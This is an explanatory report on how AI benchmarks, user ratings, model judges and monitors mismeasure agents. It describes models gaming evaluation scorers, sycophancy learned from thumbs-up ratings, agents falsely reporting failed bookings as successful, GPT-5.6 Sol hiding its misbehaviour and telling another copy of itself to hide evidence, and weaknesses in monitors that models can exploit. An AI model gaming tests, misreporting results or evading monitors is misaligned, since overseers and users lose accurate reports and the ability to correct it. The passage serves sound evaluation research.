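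The audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Some models solved tasks that should have been almost impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31. In one case, its written reasoning drew on release notes that described the detail the tests required. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description, so they had probably seen those tasks in training. A test gives the same result whether the model remembered a fix or worked it out.

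OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the best pass rate on 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks in the same depth, so both counts may be too low.

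Even on the lower count of broken tasks, at most 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may come from tests that accept incomplete solutions. The engineers found this fault more often than the AI agents did.

When developers use an overly strict test for training, correct work gets no reward, which slows learning and favours models that happen to remember the required detail. A thin test directly rewards incomplete work.

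### Code that passes but nobody would accept

In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared SWE-bench Verified's tests with the judgement of people who maintain the benchmark's software projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests would not have been accepted. On average, the models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted approval rates.

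The maintainers rejected some solutions for poor style, some for breaking unrelated code, and some for not fixing the problem at all. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study was also from 2025. But if developers train a model only on whether its code passes tests, the training doesn't reward improvement in anything else the maintainers care about.

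METR's maintainers also checked 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid solution to only one of those tasks. This need not conflict with OpenAI's first audit, which deliberately examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests should be most common. METR's sample is too small to show how often the tests reject good work across the whole benchmark.

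The gap between tests and human review may be wider for larger tasks. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a small trial in which an agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review. The human solutions to those tasks averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR used its own staff as reviewers in the earlier trial, so task size isn't the only difference.

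### Passing without solving anything

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how high an agent could score on eight well-known benchmarks without doing any of the tasks. Their agent scored 100% or close to it on six, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the last (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). The researchers blame poor isolation between the agents and the programs that score them. An agent that can reach the scoring program, or the files that program reads, can change its score without doing the task.

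The team's leader, Hao Wang, has also published BenchJack, a tool that automates this kind of audit. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), the tool tries to get the highest score it can without doing the intended work. A high score confirms that the flaw is real and measures how much it matters.

The Berkeley agent was designed to cheat, so its scores don't show that any published result is false. But ordinary models sometimes cheat too. In 2025, METR found that models including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed its evaluations. According to Buntz, they did so in every attempt at certain tasks where they could see how the scoring worked.

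METR caught many of these cases with automated monitors that read the models' *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working on a problem. METR concluded that the models were aware that users didn't want them to cheat. It also tested how much a chain of thought reveals by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, a monitor could almost always tell from the text that it had used one.

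In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer key.

### One model, three time horizons

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on how METR counted cheating. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as trying to score better by exploiting a bug in the evaluation or using a forbidden strategy. On its standard setup, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated.

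| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each row makes a different assumption about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would have solved none of those tasks, which is probably too pessimistic. Counting it as success assumes the model would have solved all of them. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

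METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of competing models. That conclusion is reasonable, though some of the other scores may have the same weakness.

All three estimates also depend on METR noticing the cheating, since an undetected case counts as an ordinary success. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and credited OpenAI for not training the model on its chain of thought, because such training could have taught it to hide its intentions. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might be more worried, as it could have learned to avoid detection.

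### Ratings from users

A thumbs-up records how a user felt about a reply soon after reading it. It can't reflect anything the user doesn't know yet, or effects that build up over many conversations.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this contributed to a failed update of GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and began to withdraw it on Monday.

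The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment rather than an experiment, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

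OpenAI had several checks that could have caught the problem before release. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial used measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it could easily miss the same things as the training signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the other results were positive, and later said this was "the wrong call".

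The majority was wrong because its members could fail for the same reason, as with the frozen sensors on the Airbus. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only check that didn't depend on a test someone had already thought to write or on whether users were pleased. OpenAI has since said it will block releases based on such impressions, even when the measurements look good.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment with a medical chatbot. Patients asked a question and suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer, and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. It became more sycophantic in training, even though a correct answer always earned at least as much as agreeing with the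 patient.

A rating that mostly rewards accuracy can still train a model to be sycophantic if agreeing is easier than being right. A model that always agrees with the patient gets 1 point half the time and 0.5 the other half, an average of 0.75. A model that ignores the patient's suggestion and is right with probability q averages about q. Agreeing is therefore the better strategy for any model that would be right less than three-quarters of the time on its own.

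Training on ratings may also lead a model to treat some users worse than others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. An average rating would hardly reveal this, and a check of randomly chosen conversations would mostly find good behaviour. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

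### A judge that sees the last screenshot

Many computer tasks have no automatic test, and human raters are too slow to score thousands of attempts, so developers can use another model as the judge. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained agents to operate desktop programs by clicking and typing. A vision model received the instruction and a screenshot of the final screen, and judged whether the agent had completed the task. It had no record of the agent's earlier actions or of anything the final screen didn't show, such as the contents of a closed file.

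The researchers treat the judge as a sensor with two known error rates. Let m be the probability that it misses a real success, and f the probability that it accepts a failure. If v is its verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure, the corrected reward is

(v − f) ÷ (1 − m − f).

If the judge misses 20% of successes and accepts 10% of failures, the corrected reward is 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or 1.29, for a "success" verdict and −0.14 for a "failure" verdict. Real successes then receive 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and real failures receive 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. Individual rewards are still wrong, but the average is right for both kinds of attempt.

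Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 7,560 tasks for three operating systems and set aside a third, with human labels, to estimate the judge's error rates. They trained agents on the rest and on tasks from other collections, then tested the agents on three existing benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
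| Raw verdicts, one agent for all systems | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| Corrected rewards, one agent for all systems | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| Raw verdicts, a separate agent for each system | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| Corrected rewards, a separate agent for each system | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

Even raw verdicts helped on every benchmark, although the paper's conclusion mistakenly describes them as slightly harmful on OSWorld. Correcting the verdicts raised success by another 5.1 points on average for the separate agents.

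It is less clear why the correction helped. If the judge's error rates are constant, the average raw verdict is f + (1 − m − f) × the true success rate, which rises and falls with the true success rate. Raw and corrected rewards therefore favour the same behaviour, at least among attempts of equal length. The correction should matter more for a single agent trained on all three systems, because the judge's error rates differ between systems and raw verdicts would reward success unequally. But that agent gained less, between 1.4 and 2 points. The larger gains for separate agents may therefore come from the correction rescaling the rewards, which Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge can affect training stability.

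### When the correction fails

The correction is unreliable when the judge is only slightly better than guessing. If the judge misses half of all successes and accepts 40% of failures, the formula's denominator is 0.1. A "success" verdict then gives a reward of 6 and a "failure" verdict gives −4, so a few lucky verdicts can dominate training. Small mistakes in the estimated error rates also grow tenfold. If the judge actually accepts 45% of failures, the average reward for a failure is 0.5 instead of 0.

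A more serious problem is that the agent changes during training, and the judge's error rates can change with it. Suppose an agent finds a way of finishing that looks right on the screen but doesn't save the work, and the judge accepts 90% of these failures. In the earlier example, the correction still assumes that f is 10%. Each fake success then earns an average of

0.9 × 1.29 − 0.1 × 0.14 ≈ 1.14,

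compared with 1 for a real success. The raw verdicts would also have favoured the fake, by 0.9 to 0.8, and the correction slightly widens the gap. The formula removes errors that are unrelated to what the agent does, but not those the agent can produce on purpose.

Sumyk and Kosovan recognise that error rates may vary with the type of task and shift as the agent improves, and suggest estimating a separate rate for each type. That would help with ordinary variation, but to catch a way of faking success that the agent discovers during training, people would also have to keep labelling samples of its latest attempts. If they looked only at the final screenshot, they would make the same mistake as the judge.

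### Adding a monitor's verdict to training

A developer who knows that a test can be gamed can add a second judge, or *monitor*, that deducts points when it detects gaming. In another of their experiments, Wong and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass without solving them. They repeated each setting ten times and measured how many problems the model could solve with the loophole closed.

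When the monitor was a large language model, the trained model solved 12.7% of the problems, hardly more than before training and far fewer than a model trained without the loophole. When the monitor was a probe on the model's internal activity, the trained model did slightly worse than before training. Using a more capable language model as the monitor raised the success rate to 19.4%, even though the monitors had been about equally accurate when tested beforehand.

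Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors whose errors were completely random. These prevented gaming and improved real performance at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. Under their reward scheme, a good enough monitor can make honest work the better strategy. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. With a penalty of 3 points and a monitor that is right 90% of the time, gaming the tests earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt with a 35% chance of success earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

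On these figures, gaming becomes the better strategy again if the monitor's accuracy falls below about 83%. A monitor with random errors stays equally accurate, but a real monitor has consistent weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit. The comparison also depends on how hard the problems are. If the model could solve half of them, an honest attempt would earn 1.7 instead of 1.25. This may partly explain why models trained on easier problems gamed the tests less often and solved about 4 percentage points more problems afterwards.

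In the medical chatbot experiment, improved monitors reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with at most a small loss of accuracy. But Wong and colleagues report that no method completely prevented gaming without some loss of performance. They tested only one small model, on tasks where they knew the loophole in advance. A developer who knows the loophole in a real training task would usually do better to close it.

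### Tool outputs and reports of success

An agent relies on its tools' output to learn what has happened as it works. That output usually describes the tool's part of the job, but the result the user wants may depend on something else. A mail program, for instance, may report a message as sent once a server accepts it, whether or not it reaches the recipient. The lamp at Three Mile Island had the same weakness, since it showed that the signal to close had gone to the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

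Agents that work from screenshots have a similar problem. Sumyk and Kosovan mention *silent failures*, in which an action doesn't work but no error appears, for example because a page was still loading or one window covered another. The screenshot afterwards may look just like one taken after a success, so both the agent and a judge that sees only the final screenshot will often miss the failure.

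A small chance of undetected failure in each action can add up over a long task. Suppose each action succeeds 90% of the time, and 60% of failures produce an error message. When no message appears, the probability that the action worked is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.04), or about 96%. But if a task needs 20 independent actions and none produces an error message, the probability that they all worked is only about 42%, so an agent that reports success will be wrong more often than right.

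Checking the result is more effective than watching for errors at every step. If the agent's reopening of the finished file reveals 90% of the remaining failures, a check that finds no failure raises the probability that everything worked from 42% to 88%. The check has to use a different source from the original tool.

An agent may also detect a failure and report success anyway. In one task used by Williams and colleagues, the model was supposed to make a booking for a user, but the booking system returned an error. Models trained on user ratings learned to claim that the booking had gone through, because the simulated users rated good news more highly and, like real customers, couldn't immediately check it. A more reliable booking tool would reduce the number of failures, but the model would learn to report the remaining ones only if the ratings depended on whether the booking existed.

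Having a second agent check the first one's report may not help if both are copies of the same model. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and the incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide the evidence. A tool-generated log that neither copy can alter would be a more independent check.

### What else a model learns by gaming tests

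A model that learns to game one test may also start to misbehave in ways that nobody rewarded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to game programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to game the tests, it also became more likely to pretend to share its developers' goals, cooperate with people who had harmful aims, and sabotage work in other tasks.

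One possible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that cheating is wrong, so being rewarded for cheating made it more likely to act like a dishonest person in general. The researchers tested this idea by telling the model during training that gaming the tests was acceptable. It still gamed them, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The rewards were the same in both cases, so this is fairly strong evidence that the wider effects came from how the model interpreted the gaming.

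The experiment provides less evidence about how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers had prepared the model to find the loopholes. Wong and colleagues warn that such preparation may affect whether results carry over to other settings, and they designed their own tasks so that gaming would emerge without it. Telling a model that gaming is acceptable also does not make its scores more accurate.
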